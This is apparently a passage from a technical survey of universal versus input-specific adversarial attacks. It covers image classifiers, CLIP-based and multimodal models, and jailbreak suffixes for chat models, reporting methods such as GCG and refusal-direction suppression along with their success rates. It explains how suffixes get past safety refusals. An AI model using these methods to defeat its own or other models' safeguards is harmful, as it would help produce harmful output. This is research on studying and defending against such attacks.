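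Shortening v to fit the budget can undo earlier progress. Suppose the classifier changes its label for picture A once the first value of v reaches 3, and for picture B once the second value reaches 3. Processing A makes v (3, 0), and processing B then makes it (3, 3), which has length 4.24. A budget of 5 allows this v, which changes both labels. If the budget is 4, the algorithm shortens v to (2.83, 2.83), which changes neither label, although (3, 0) changed one. No vector of length 4 changes both, while an input-specific attacker needs only a length of 3 for each picture.

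### Fooling rates on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on six networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. X contained 10,000 photographs, ten per class, and they measured the fooling rate on 50,000 others. The last column of the table shows results from *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used a better search with the same l-infinity budget.

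| Network | 2016 algorithm, l2 norm 2,000 | 2016 algorithm, l-infinity norm 10 | 2025 algorithm, l-infinity norm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | not tested |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | not tested |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 92.9% |

The 2016 fooling rates on new pictures were within 2.4 percentage points of the rates on X, so the perturbations also worked on pictures that were not used to build them. Most of the pictures whose labels changed received one of a few dominant labels, although the algorithm did not target particular labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space.

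A perturbation computed from a small set X of pictures can still fool the network on new ones. With 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, the 2016 algorithm fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures. Zhang and colleagues reached 88.1% from 500 pictures. When they reran the 2016 algorithm, it reached only 15.9% from 500 pictures and 55.0% from 10,000, compared with the published 78.9% for 10,000. Differences in code or in the copy of the network can evidently change the results a lot, so small differences between papers' results mean little.

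The newer method raises the average loss over batches of images instead of adding up DeepFool steps. Before each update of the perturbation, it slightly adjusts the network's weights, and then the images, to make the network more confident in the original labels and therefore harder to fool. These adjustments start small and grow over 20 passes through the data. On VGG-16, the computation took 2 hours and 21 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for plain gradient steps.

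### The gap in budget

The universal perturbation's l2 norm of 2,000 is about 4% of the norm of an average ImageNet picture. DeepFool's input-specific perturbations averaged 0.27% of the picture's norm on CaffeNet and 0.19% on GoogLeNet. The universal perturbation is therefore about 15 times as large as the average input-specific one on CaffeNet and about 21 times as large on GoogLeNet.

An estimate in the 2016 paper on universal perturbations implies a larger ratio. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of most pictures. This is the distance to the decision boundary multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values. With about 150,000 values, the square root is about 390, so the distance is about 50. A universal perturbation of norm 2,000 is 40 times that distance.

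| Perturbation | Approximate l2 norm | Share of an average picture's norm |
|---|---|---|
| Input-specific, implied by the noise estimate | 50 | 0.1% |
| Input-specific, DeepFool average on GoogLeNet | 95 | 0.19% |
| Input-specific, DeepFool average on CaffeNet | 135 | 0.27% |
| Universal, fooling 82% to 90% of pictures | 2,000 | 4% |
| Random noise | 20,000 | 40% |

Maheshwari and colleagues ran DeepFool against AlexNet and VGG-19 on 16,500 ImageNet images and also found average perturbations of around a thousandth of the image's norm.

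These ratios are rough and probably overstate the gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the norm of 2,000 in advance because a perturbation of that size is hard to see, and did not look for the smallest universal perturbation that works. The 2025 results suggest that a better search could match the 2016 fooling rates with a smaller perturbation.

The averages also don't show how much pictures differ in the size of change needed to fool a network. In the tests by Maheshwari and colleagues, these sizes ranged over several orders of magnitude. To fool 85% of pictures, an input-specific attacker must allow changes up to the 85th percentile of the sizes needed, which may be well above the average. A proper comparison would be between that limit and the smallest universal perturbation with the same fooling rate. DeepFool's errors have the opposite effect, since the true input-specific distances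 may be shorter than those it finds. All of these networks date from 2015 or earlier, so the ratio may be quite different for current models.

The gap between universal and random vectors is easier to establish, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted the fooling rate against the norm for both. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of norm 2,000 fooled 85% of pictures, and random vectors of the same norm fooled 10%. They also scaled an input-specific perturbation, made for one random picture, to various norms and added it to all the others. It did far worse than the universal perturbation, as did the sum of many input-specific ones. So an attacker can't get a good universal perturbation just by enlarging an input-specific one. Random vectors confined to 100 directions that the decision boundaries share fooled 38% of pictures, more than unrestricted random vectors did, which fits the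 geometric explanation of why universal perturbations exist.

A small replication found the same pattern. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, Waris Radji attacked VGG-11, a smaller network, retrained to recognise 20 classes. The 1,000 pictures in X came from a larger validation set. At a norm of 2,000, the perturbation fooled the network on 56% of the pictures in X and 40% of the whole validation set. A random vector needed a norm of about 10,000 to fool it on 40%.

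### The gap in success at equal budget

A universal perturbation that fools 98.4% of images can trail an input-specific attack by at most 1.6 percentage points, because no attack can fool more than 100%. In the 2025 results, at an l-infinity norm of 10, the largest possible gap is 2.2 points on VGG-19, 6.7 on GoogLeNet and 7.1 on ResNet-152.

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) measured input-specific attacks on VGG-16 at the same budget. Its baseline, which treats the network as linear around each image, had a fooling rate of 99.4%. This is one percentage point higher than the universal rate of 98.4%, though the two papers may have used different copies of the network.

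We therefore can't learn much about the tradeoff from a budget this large. If universal perturbations need many times the budget that input-specific ones do, the difference in success rates must be much larger at some smaller budget, where input-specific attacks work on most images and universal ones don't.

The gap between universal and input-specific perturbations also reappears when the attack has a harder goal. Park and colleagues tried to make the network give a specific wrong label, on a ten-class version of ImageNet with an l2 budget of 6. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so this budget corresponds to 1,530 on the scale from 0 to 255, a little below the 2016 budget. Input-specific perturbations succeeded on all the training pictures, while universal ones succeeded on only some.

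Universal perturbations had the advantage of being less sensitive to position. Park and colleagues shifted both kinds of perturbation horizontally or vertically before adding them to the pictures. Input-specific perturbations fell to the 10% expected by chance after a shift of more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept part of their effect. An attacker who can't line up the perturbation exactly with the picture may therefore prefer a universal one.

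### From one picture to 256

Park and colleagues also varied K, the number of pictures that one perturbation has to serve, to see how its contents change. They followed a method that other researchers had developed for input-specific attacks:

1. Take a picture and choose a new label for it at random.
2. Compute a perturbation that makes an existing network give the picture this new label, and add it to the picture.
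3. Store the perturbed picture under the new label, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "truck".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The new labels are unrelated to what the pictures originally showed, so the network has to learn from the perturbations. If it then recognises real trucks, the perturbations must contain patterns, possibly invisible to people, that real trucks also have.

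| Pictures per perturbation (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network on ordinary pictures | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

These figures measure how much useful information about the labels a perturbation contains, not its attack success rate. Park and colleagues removed the pictures on which the universal perturbation had failed, so those failures could not lower the accuracy. A perturbation with K = 256 may fool the original network on many pictures and still contain very little that a new network can learn from.

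Most of the fall in accuracy happens by K = 32, although accuracy is higher at K = 4 than at K = 2. Park and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls because several pictures share one budget, so that each gets a weaker perturbation. With two pictures and a budget of 6, each would get the equivalent of 3, so they made input-specific perturbations with a budget of 3. The new network reached 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for K = 2 and slightly above the result for the full budget. Splitting the budget therefore doesn't explain the loss. They suggest that a shared perturbation has to interact with different features in each picture, which makes it a different kind of perturbation and not just a weaker one.

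As K grew, the perturbations also became easier for people to interpret. From about K = 64, a perturbation aimed at the label "bird" contained shapes that looked like birds. Universal perturbations seem to rely on a few patterns that work on almost any image, while input-specific ones exploit many fainter patterns that also help the classifier recognize ordinary images.

### One perturbation per class

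An attacker who knows an image's class can use a perturbation made for that class. The best class-wise attack is at least as successful as the best universal one, by the same reasoning as in the basic inequality.

Gupta and colleagues compute class-wise perturbations from the network's weights, without images or iterative search. Removing the network's nonlinear steps leaves a linear classifier with one weight vector per class. To attack a class, they raise each pixel value by the full budget if the class's weight for that pixel is below the average weight of the other classes, and lower it by the same amount otherwise.

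On VGG-16 with an l-infinity norm of 10, this shortcut fooled the classifier on 46.0% of pictures, compared with 99.4% for the input-specific baseline. On CIFAR-10 with a norm of 16, the rates were 51.8% and 97.5%. Most of these gaps of around 50 points come from the shortcut rather than from sharing a perturbation within a class, since a single perturbation for all 1,000 classes later fooled VGG-16 on 98.4% of pictures.

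Gupta and colleagues' own tests support this. They first changed the input-specific attack to aim at the average of the other classes instead of the nearest one, which lowered its success rate on VGG-16 only to 96.2%. The rate fell to 46.0% when they also replaced the real network with its linear version, the step that makes the perturbation the same for the whole class.

The attack's success rate also varied widely between classes. On VGG-16, it fooled the network on fewer than 20% of pictures in each of 77 classes and on more than 80% in each of 37 others. Each class's rate differed by only 11 percentage points on average between VGG-16 and ResNet-18, so some classes seem to be harder to attack whatever the network.

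Restricting each universal perturbation to one class of pictures restored little of the information that Park and colleagues measured. A network trained on universal perturbations reached 23.2% accuracy on ordinary pictures. This rose to 23.9% when each perturbation was made for a single class, such as dogs, and to 27.1% for a single subclass, such as terriers. All three accuracies are far below the 74.5% for input-specific perturbations, so the number of pictures per perturbation seems to matter more than their variety.

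### Networks trained to resist attacks

Training a network on universal perturbations gives limited protection if the attacker can compute new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and continued its training with one of them added to about half of the pictures. A new universal perturbation fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7% before retraining. When they repeated the procedure, the rate rose to 80.0%.

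Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, had more success with a method that doesn't train on universal perturbations. They noticed that a universal perturbation makes a few units dominate the network's deeper layers, whatever the picture shows. Their method alters ordinary pictures to produce the same effect and trains the network to label them correctly anyway. It needs at most 5% of the original training data.

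Sun and colleagues made eight universal perturbations for each of seven networks, with each perturbation aimed at a specific label. They then retrained the networks and tested the same perturbations again. The average success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about 2 percentage points. Perturbations recomputed for the retrained networks might do better, as they did against VGG-F in 2016.

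TRADES, an established method that trains against input-specific attacks, lowered the success rate of universal attacks to 2.2% but reduced accuracy by 11 points. This matches the pattern in certified training, where protecting against input-specific attacks reduces accuracy more than protecting against universal ones alone.

Training against input-specific attacks may widen the universality gap. Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to withstand input-specific perturbations with an l2 norm of 6, though these still lowered its accuracy from 86.7% to 59.8%. They used a norm of 30, five times as large, to make a universal perturbation that affected this network. A universal perturbation made for an ordinary network had no effect on the ResNet-18 at any size they tried.

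In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gupta and colleagues took the five directions that input-specific perturbations for different pictures shared most, and drew random perturbations from them. These fooled an ordinary network on 36% of pictures, but fooled a network trained against attacks on only 1.7%. Input-specific perturbations for the second network had little in common, which suggests that a universal attack on it has few shared directions to use.

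### Current multimodal models

Most recent work on universal perturbations targets models that process both images and text. It shows that universal attacks still work, but it doesn't establish how much better input-specific attacks would be.

The strongest results are for models that match pictures with captions. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) tested universal attacks on several versions of CLIP, a widely used model of this type. The picture perturbations had an l-infinity norm of 12 on the scale from 0 to 255, and an attack succeeded if the model no longer ranked the right match first. When the model had to find the caption for a picture, the best universal perturbation of the picture alone, made with full access to the weights, succeeded 98.2% of the time on one version of CLIP and 92.4% on another.

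They state that input-specific and class-wise perturbations are generally more effective, but they don't measure either. Their results show that the advantage could be at most 1.8 and 7.6 percentage points on these two versions. As with the older classifiers, the perturbation budget is too large for the success rate to show much of a gap. CLIP dates from 2021, but many newer models use it to process images. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found single perturbations that, at the same budget, also work on some of those newer models.

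Attacks succeed much less often when the attacker wants a chatbot to give a particular answer. *VisInject* (2026) tested universal perturbations with an l-infinity norm of 16 on four open models that answer questions about pictures. The perturbations changed the reply in 66.4% of 6,615 tests, and another language model judged the change to be substantial or complete in 46.6%. But they put the attacker's intended content into the reply in only 0.756% of tests, or about 50 replies, and reproduced it word for word in two. The success rate is therefore almost 90 times as high when any change counts as when the reply must contain the intended content.

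Specific goals are difficult for input-specific attacks too. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports attacks that alter one picture so that a model treats it as another, randomly chosen picture. The success rate exceeded 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but stayed around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. The difference between 45% and 0.756% doesn't estimate the universality gap, because the models, goals and budgets differ, and success rates also vary greatly between models.

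The gap between universal and input-specific attacks is probably sizeable when the goal is to make a model see a chosen target. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) looks for one perturbation that does this in any picture. An input-specific attack can use details of the picture to match it to the target piece by piece. A universal perturbation can't, and its success also depends heavily on where the search starts. Changing the search to address these problems raised success on new pictures by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0 over the best earlier universal method, so the earlier results understated what one perturbation could do.

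When a model accepts several images at once, the attacker's budget also includes the number of images that may be altered. In *LAMP* (2026), the attack succeeded more often with larger perturbations, and considerably more often when two images were altered instead of one. Altering more than two added little. With two altered images, the attack still succeeded often at small perturbation sizes, so a comparison with input-specific attacks on these models has to hold both perturbation size and the number of altered images fixed.

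## Experiments on language model suffixes

In several experiments on language models, one suffix used on every request succeeded more often than suffixes computed separately for each request, the opposite of what was expected. This happens mainly because the usual search is bad at finding tailored suffixes. Even so, the true universality gap seems to be small on some older models, and studies of how suffixes work suggest why.

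### Searching for one suffix over many requests

GCG improves a suffix by repeatedly swapping tokens and keeping the swap with the best score. A tailored search scores each swap on a single request, while a universal search combines the swap's scores on many requests.

Suppose suffix P scores 0.2 on one request and 3.0 on another, and suffix Q scores 1.0 on both, where lower is better. A search tailored to the first request keeps P, but a search over both requests keeps Q because Q's total is 2.0 and P's is 3.2.

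Wallace and colleagues introduced this approach for text in 2019, averaging the gradient and the score over batches of inputs. Zou and colleagues adapted it to chatbots in 2023. They limited the size of each request's gradient before summing the gradients, so no single request could dominate the choice of swaps. They also started with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using every request from the start.

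They built one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. For comparison, they computed a tailored suffix for each of 100 requests. They ran both experiments with GCG and with AutoPrompt, an older search method that tests token swaps at only one position per step.

| Model and search | Tailored suffixes | One suffix, on the 25 requests used to build it | One suffix, on 100 new requests |
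|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B, GCG | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoPrompt | 45% | 36% | 35% |

Attacks on Vicuna succeed so easily that the results can't show much difference between universal and tailored suffixes. On Llama-2, the universal suffix was 28 percentage points ahead of the tailored ones with GCG and 10 points behind with AutoPrompt. The model and the suffix length were the same in both cases, so which kind of attack looked stronger depended on the search method.

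Finding the universal suffix took more computation than finding a single tailored suffix, because scoring a candidate on up to 25 requests takes up to 25 times as much work as scoring it on one. In total, however, the 100 tailored searches took at least four times as much work as the universal search.

### Fifty suffixes tried on fifty requests

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found the same reversal without optimizing over several requests. They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the benchmark Zou and colleagues created, and used GCG to compute a 20-token suffix for each one. They tried every suffix on every request, for 2,500 combinations per model, and used another language model, Llama Guard 2, to classify whether each reply was harmful.

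They define three success rates:

- The individual rate is the share of requests on which the suffix made for that request succeeds.
- The average universal rate is the share of all 2,500 combinations that succeed. It is what an attacker would expect from picking one of the 50 suffixes at random and using it on everything.
- The best universal rate is the share of requests on which the most successful single suffix works.

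A smaller example with three requests shows how these rates can come apart.

| | Suffix made for A | Suffix made for B | Suffix made for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Request B | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Request C | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

Only B's suffix works on its own request, so the individual rate is 1/3. Five of the nine combinations succeed, so the average universal rate is 5/9. B's suffix works on all three requests, so the best universal rate is 100%.

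Huang and colleagues tested five small open models from 2023 and 2024, with full access to the weights. The best universal rate was higher than the individual rate on all five.

| Model | Individual rate | Best universal rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 34% | 88% | 54 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| Llama-3 | 2% | 18% | 16 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 92% | 100% | 8 |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 78% | 80% | 2 |

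This report corrects the figures for Vicuna and the two Mistral models because the paper's main table of these results seems to have three column headings in the wrong order. The table's entries agree with the text and the other tables only if the headings are rearranged. As printed, the table shows a reversal of 26 points on Vicuna, 60 on Mistral-v0.1 and 72 on Mistral-v0.2. With the corrected headings, the reversal is large on Llama-2 and Vicuna but is only a single request out of 50 on Mistral-v0.2.

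One of the paper's appendix tables also gives Llama-2's individual rate as 54% instead of 34%. The best universal suffix has a much higher rate than either figure.

The reversal also occurs with AutoDAN-Zhu, a search that produces more readable text than GCG. On Vicuna, its individual rate was 6% and its best universal rate was 18%.

### Why the tailored suffixes did worse

A single suffix succeeds on 88% of these requests on Llama-2, so by the basic inequality, the best tailored suffixes must succeed on at least 88%. GCG's tailored suffixes succeeded on 34%, so its search fell at least 54 percentage points short of the best possible rate. Huang and colleagues suggest three reasons for this gap and partly test each.

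The results of a search depend heavily on chance. GCG tests randomly chosen swaps, so two searches for the same request can end with very different suffixes. When Huang and colleagues repeated the searches with ten different random seeds, the number of requests on which each suffix worked varied considerably. The individual rate uses only one result per request, while the best universal rate uses the best of 50. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) exploits this variation by running many short searches and selecting which of the resulting suffixes to continue.

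The request used in the search also affects how universal the suffix is. Huang and colleagues took the five requests that had produced the most universal suffixes on Llama-2 and the five that had produced the least universal ones, then searched again with other seeds. Suffixes from the top five were still significantly more successful. But the request that produced the best suffix changed from seed to seed, so an attacker can't easily tell in advance which request to use.

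The remaining explanation is that the search optimizes the wrong objective. GCG raises the probability of a particular opening, such as "Sure, here is", but a model can begin that way and then refuse. A suffix may therefore score well on the request it was optimized for without making the model comply. On Llama-3, the most universal suffix failed on its original request but worked on nine others.

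Huang and colleagues also report that the average universal rate was higher than the individual rate. If that were true, an attacker would do better to optimize a suffix for some other request picked at random than for the intended one, which would be a striking sign of a bad objective. Their own appendix casts doubt on this result for Llama-2. There, the 250 suffixes made for all five models worked on an average of 1.37 requests each, apparently out of 50. Even if the 50 suffixes made for Llama-2 accounted for all of these successes, they would average 6.85 requests each, or about 14%, well below the individual rate of 34%. There is much stronger evidence that the best of 50 suffixes beats tailored ones than that a random one does.

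The most convincing test of the objective is to replace it. Earlier research had found that when a chat model refuses a request, its internal activations shift in one characteristic direction, whatever the request is about. Huang and colleagues' new objective, IRIS, adds a penalty for activation in this "refusal direction" to GCG's score. It also replaces the standard opening with the reply the model gives when researchers remove the refusal direction from its activations.

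IRIS raised the individual rate on Llama-3 from 2% with GCG to 58%. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement, since adding it with the standard opening already raised the rate to 50%. The suffix length and the number of search steps were the same, so effective tailored suffixes had existed for at least 58% of the requests, but GCG had missed most of them.

The 58% is also far above the 18% that GCG's best universal suffix reached on Llama-3, so the results are again in the expected order. But the two figures come from different objectives. A fair comparison would use the best universal suffix that IRIS can find for the same model.

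These results limit how large the true universality gap can be. One suffix worked on 88% of the requests on Llama-2, so tailored suffixes can do at most 12 points better on those requests. The same reasoning gives a maximum gap of 18 points on Vicuna, 20 on Mistral-v0.2 and zero on Mistral-v0.1. On Llama-3 the gap could be as large as 82 points, because the best known universal suffix in this experiment worked on only 18% of requests.

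### Does the best suffix work on new requests?

Huang and colleagues used the same 50 requests to choose the best of 50 suffixes and to measure its success, which makes it look better than it is. If all 50 suffixes had a true success rate of 5%, the best of them would most likely succeed on six or seven of the 50 requests (12% to 14%) by chance.

To check for this, Huang and colleagues tested the best suffix for Llama-2 on 50 requests from another dataset, none of which they had used to make or choose a suffix. Its success rate fell from 88% to 80%. Part of this drop may come from the change of dataset, so selection added at most a few points to the original figure. The new rate is still more than twice the individual rate on the original requests.

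The 2023 results are consistent with this, since the suffix that Zou and colleagues built on 25 requests scored only four points lower on new ones. The best suffix's lead over the tailored suffixes on Llama-3 is less certain, because it rests on nine successes against one.

### How universal suffixes drown out the request

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied why some of their 1,200 single-request suffixes worked on many more requests than others. The suffixes were made for Gemma2, a small open model, and came from only 300 searches, because the researchers also saved suffixes from intermediate steps. The 1,200 suffixes are therefore not all independent evidence, but their success rates clearly vary widely.

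Chat models place a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer should begin, so in an attack these tokens come immediately after the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the suffix affects the answer mainly through these tokens. They took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, between the suffix and these tokens. Nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally stopped an attack.

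They also tried the reverse, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copying the attention output at the final tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The attention output at these few tokens is therefore usually enough to determine whether the model complies.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, they looked at the last token before the answer. Write t for the total attention output at that token, and s for the part of it that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

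(s · t) / ‖t‖².

The dominance scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. For example, let t = (4, 0), with (3, 1) coming from the suffix, (0.5, −1) from the request and (0.5, 0) from everything else. The suffix then has a dominance of 12/16 = 0.75, while the request and the rest have 0.125 each.

GCG suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers they accounted for nearly the entire attention output, and the request contributed almost nothing. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

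More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes for Gemma2, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 in the layer where the relationship was strongest. On Qwen2.5, another small model, it was 0.62 across 100 suffixes. The pattern remained among attempts that the model had refused, so it isn't simply a side effect of successful attacks looking different inside the network.

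Two interventions suggest that dominance is a cause of success. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's objective to encourage dominance, single-request suffixes became more universal on all three models they tested. When they weakened the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the final tokens, the success rate on a set of attack prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. The models' scores on ordinary tasks dropped by at most about two points.

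This helps explain why suffixes may have a smaller universality gap than image perturbations. A universal image perturbation has to push many images across decision boundaries that may lie in different directions. A suffix that outweighs the request at the point that determines whether the model refuses doesn't need to be adapted to the request's content. The model can still answer the request because later tokens can attend to it directly. Outweighing the request at that point can therefore make a suffix both strong and universal.

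The refusal direction supports the same conclusion. In the geometric examples, a universal perturbation could be small if the shortest routes across the boundary were similar for different inputs. Similarly, if a model refuses all harmful requests through roughly the same internal direction, one suffix that suppresses that direction can work on many of them.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) gives a more direct example of a suffix acting on a shared direction. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Akar searched for suffixes that produce the same activations as a steering vector but can be used without access to the model's internals. This worked almost perfectly for a vector that makes the model answer in German, and the suffixes carried over well to new prompts. For a vector that suppresses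 refusal, the suffixes usually eliminated the standard refusal phrases but only partly succeeded according to a stricter judge, so a shared internal direction evidently doesn't guarantee a strong universal jailbreak.

The attention account also leaves much of the variation between suffixes unexplained, since the correlation is only 0.55. It applies to goals that are the same for every request, such as making the model comply. If the attacker wants a different exact output for each request, drawing the model's attention away from the request may not help.

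### Comparisons at equal computing cost

A universal suffix may work better simply because more computation went into finding it. Ben-Tov and colleagues controlled for this by using the same total computation for each of the two ways of making universal suffixes that they compared. One was to run ten GCG searches, each on a separate request. The other was to run one search that optimized a single suffix over all ten requests at once. They repeated this three times per model, with different random seeds, and tested the suffixes on new requests.

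| Model | Average success of single-request suffixes, plain GCG | The same, with the objective that encourages dominance | Runs in which at least one plain suffix beat the ten-request suffix | The same, with the objective that encourages dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 11.2% | 20.9% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.1% | 9.5% | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 35.1% | 38.6% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

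On two of the three models, running separate searches and keeping the best result was usually at least as good as optimizing over many requests. On Gemma2, plain single-request searches never performed best. With only three runs per model, these results are suggestive at best. The comparison also omits the work of identifying the best of the ten suffixes, although measuring dominance could reduce that work because it requires no generated text.

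This experiment doesn't compare universal suffixes with suffixes tailored to particular requests and tested on those same requests. The attack on Jev described earlier comes closer to that comparison, since its universal suffixes beat tailored searches and cost less for more than 25 documents.

*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) compared tailored and general suffixes. Rajput and Subramanyam trained a small network on 1,686 suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues released. The network generates new suffixes without seeing the request, while its main competitor, AmpleGCG-Plus, generates suffixes for a particular request. Both methods got 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked.

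On Llama-2-13b, the general method succeeded on 96% of requests and the request-specific one on 99%. Both reached 100% on Vicuna and Mistral. Access to the request therefore raised the success rate by at most three percentage points, although rates this close to 100% can hide differences in the quality of individual suffixes. The comparison also somewhat favoured AmpleGCG-Plus, which had learned from suffixes made for Llama-2-13b, while the general method had learned from suffixes made for other models.

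The result changes if the attacker gets only one attempt. In that case tailored suffixes do better, as is usual. On Llama-2-13b, a single suffix from the general method worked on 5% of requests, compared with 22% for a suffix that GCG tailored to each request. However, the 5% is the success rate of a randomly drawn suffix, and the best universal suffix could do much better.

For each request, GCG took 367 seconds to find one suffix, while the general method produced 100 suffixes in 0.04 seconds. These times exclude computing the training suffixes and training the network. Tailored suffixes can therefore be more effective per attempt even when general ones are more effective for the computation used per request.

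### Universal triggers for text classifiers

Universal text attacks began with classifiers, and some are so strong that a tailored attack could do little better. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added the same word to the beginning of every second sentence. On pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, the best word lowered one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% and another's from 89.5% to 0.15%, so a tailored attack could lower either by at most another 0.15 percentage points.

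When the correct answer was "contradiction", the five best words lowered accuracy by an average of only 8 points on one model and 18 on the other. Wallace and colleagues trace this to biases in the training data, where certain words appear mostly with certain labels. A negative word pushes the model toward "contradiction" whatever the sentences mean, so it can cause errors only when the correct answer is something else. Whether a universal trigger succeeds thus depends on whether the model has learned a shortcut that produces the output the attacker wants.

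More specific goals were also harder to reach with language models. Wallace and colleagues added triggers to passages to make a question-answering model give a particular wrong answer, whatever the passage said. The best triggers worked on nearly half of the questions asking who, when or where, and on 32% of those asking why.

Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, attacked small language models that classify text by choosing the most probable label. Their search starts with an adjustable mixture of all possible tokens at each position, rather than swapping one token at a time. It adjusts the mixtures gradually using gradients, then picks the token with the largest weight at each position. The score also subtracts the model's bias toward each label when given no input, so that this existing bias isn't counted as an effect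 of the suffix.

They trained each suffix on five tasks together. The table gives the results on Qwen2-1.5B when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Task | Accuracy without a suffix | Change with 4 tokens | Change with 6 tokens | Change with 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91% | −17.2 points | −16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Whether one text follows from another | 83% | −5.5 points | −0.8 points | −1.6 points |
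| Whether two sentences mean the same | 77% | −28.1 points | −14.8 points | −24.2 points |
| Yes-or-no questions | 74% | −16.4 points | −12.5 points | −10.9 points |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 64% | −6.3 points | −5.5 points | −4.7 points |

The four-token suffix did more damage than the ten-token one on all five tasks, whereas Wallace and colleagues found that longer triggers worked better on film reviews. There are vastly more suffixes of ten tokens than of four, so the most likely explanation is again that the search missed the best ones. Wallace and colleagues' method, limited to four tokens and trained on the same five tasks, lowered accuracy by at most three points on any of them. A weak result for a universal suffix may therefore be due as much to the search as to the model.

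Soor and colleagues write that adding four worked examples to the prompt weakens the attack, but on Qwen2-1.5B the four-token suffix lowered accuracy more with the examples than without them on every task. On film reviews, accuracy fell by 29.8 points with the examples and 17.2 without. When the prompt includes examples, the reported changes for film reviews match those for yes-or-no questions at all three suffix lengths, which may be a copying error.

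Soor and colleagues didn't test tailored suffixes, so their results don't measure the universality gap. On film reviews, accuracy was still about 74% under the four-token suffix, so tailored suffixes of the same length could lower it by anywhere from zero to about 74 more points.

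## Attacks meant to work on many models

An attacker who can't get the target model's weights can compute the attack on other models and hope it transfers. On image classifiers, a universal perturbation usually loses about a third of its success when used on a new network. The loss varies much more for suffixes, and on some models nearly all transferred suffixes fail.

### A second constraint

The basic inequality extends to models. Write g(f, x, v) = 1 if change v succeeds on input x to model f, and 0 if it fails. With averages over models and inputs,

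max_v E_f,x[ g ] ≤ E_f[ max_v E_x[ g ] ] ≤ E_f,x[ max_v g ].

On the left, the attacker must use one change for every input and every model. In the middle, the attacker may choose a different change for each model but must use it on every input. On the right, the attacker may choose a different change for each combination of input and model. Each step to the right removes a constraint, so the best possible success rate can't fall.

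The inequality covers only models that the attacker can include in the calculation. A transfer attack targets a model that the attacker can't include, so the attacker uses surrogates, which are models whose weights are available. A change that works on every surrogate may still fail on the target. Transfer can fail either because no single change works on all the models or because such changes exist but the attacker doesn't find one using the surrogates.

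### From one classifier to another

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their 2016 perturbations on the other five networks, with the same l-infinity norm of 10.

| Network used to make the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Average on the other five | Lowest of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 50.4% | 42.1% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 42.9% | 39.2% |
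| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
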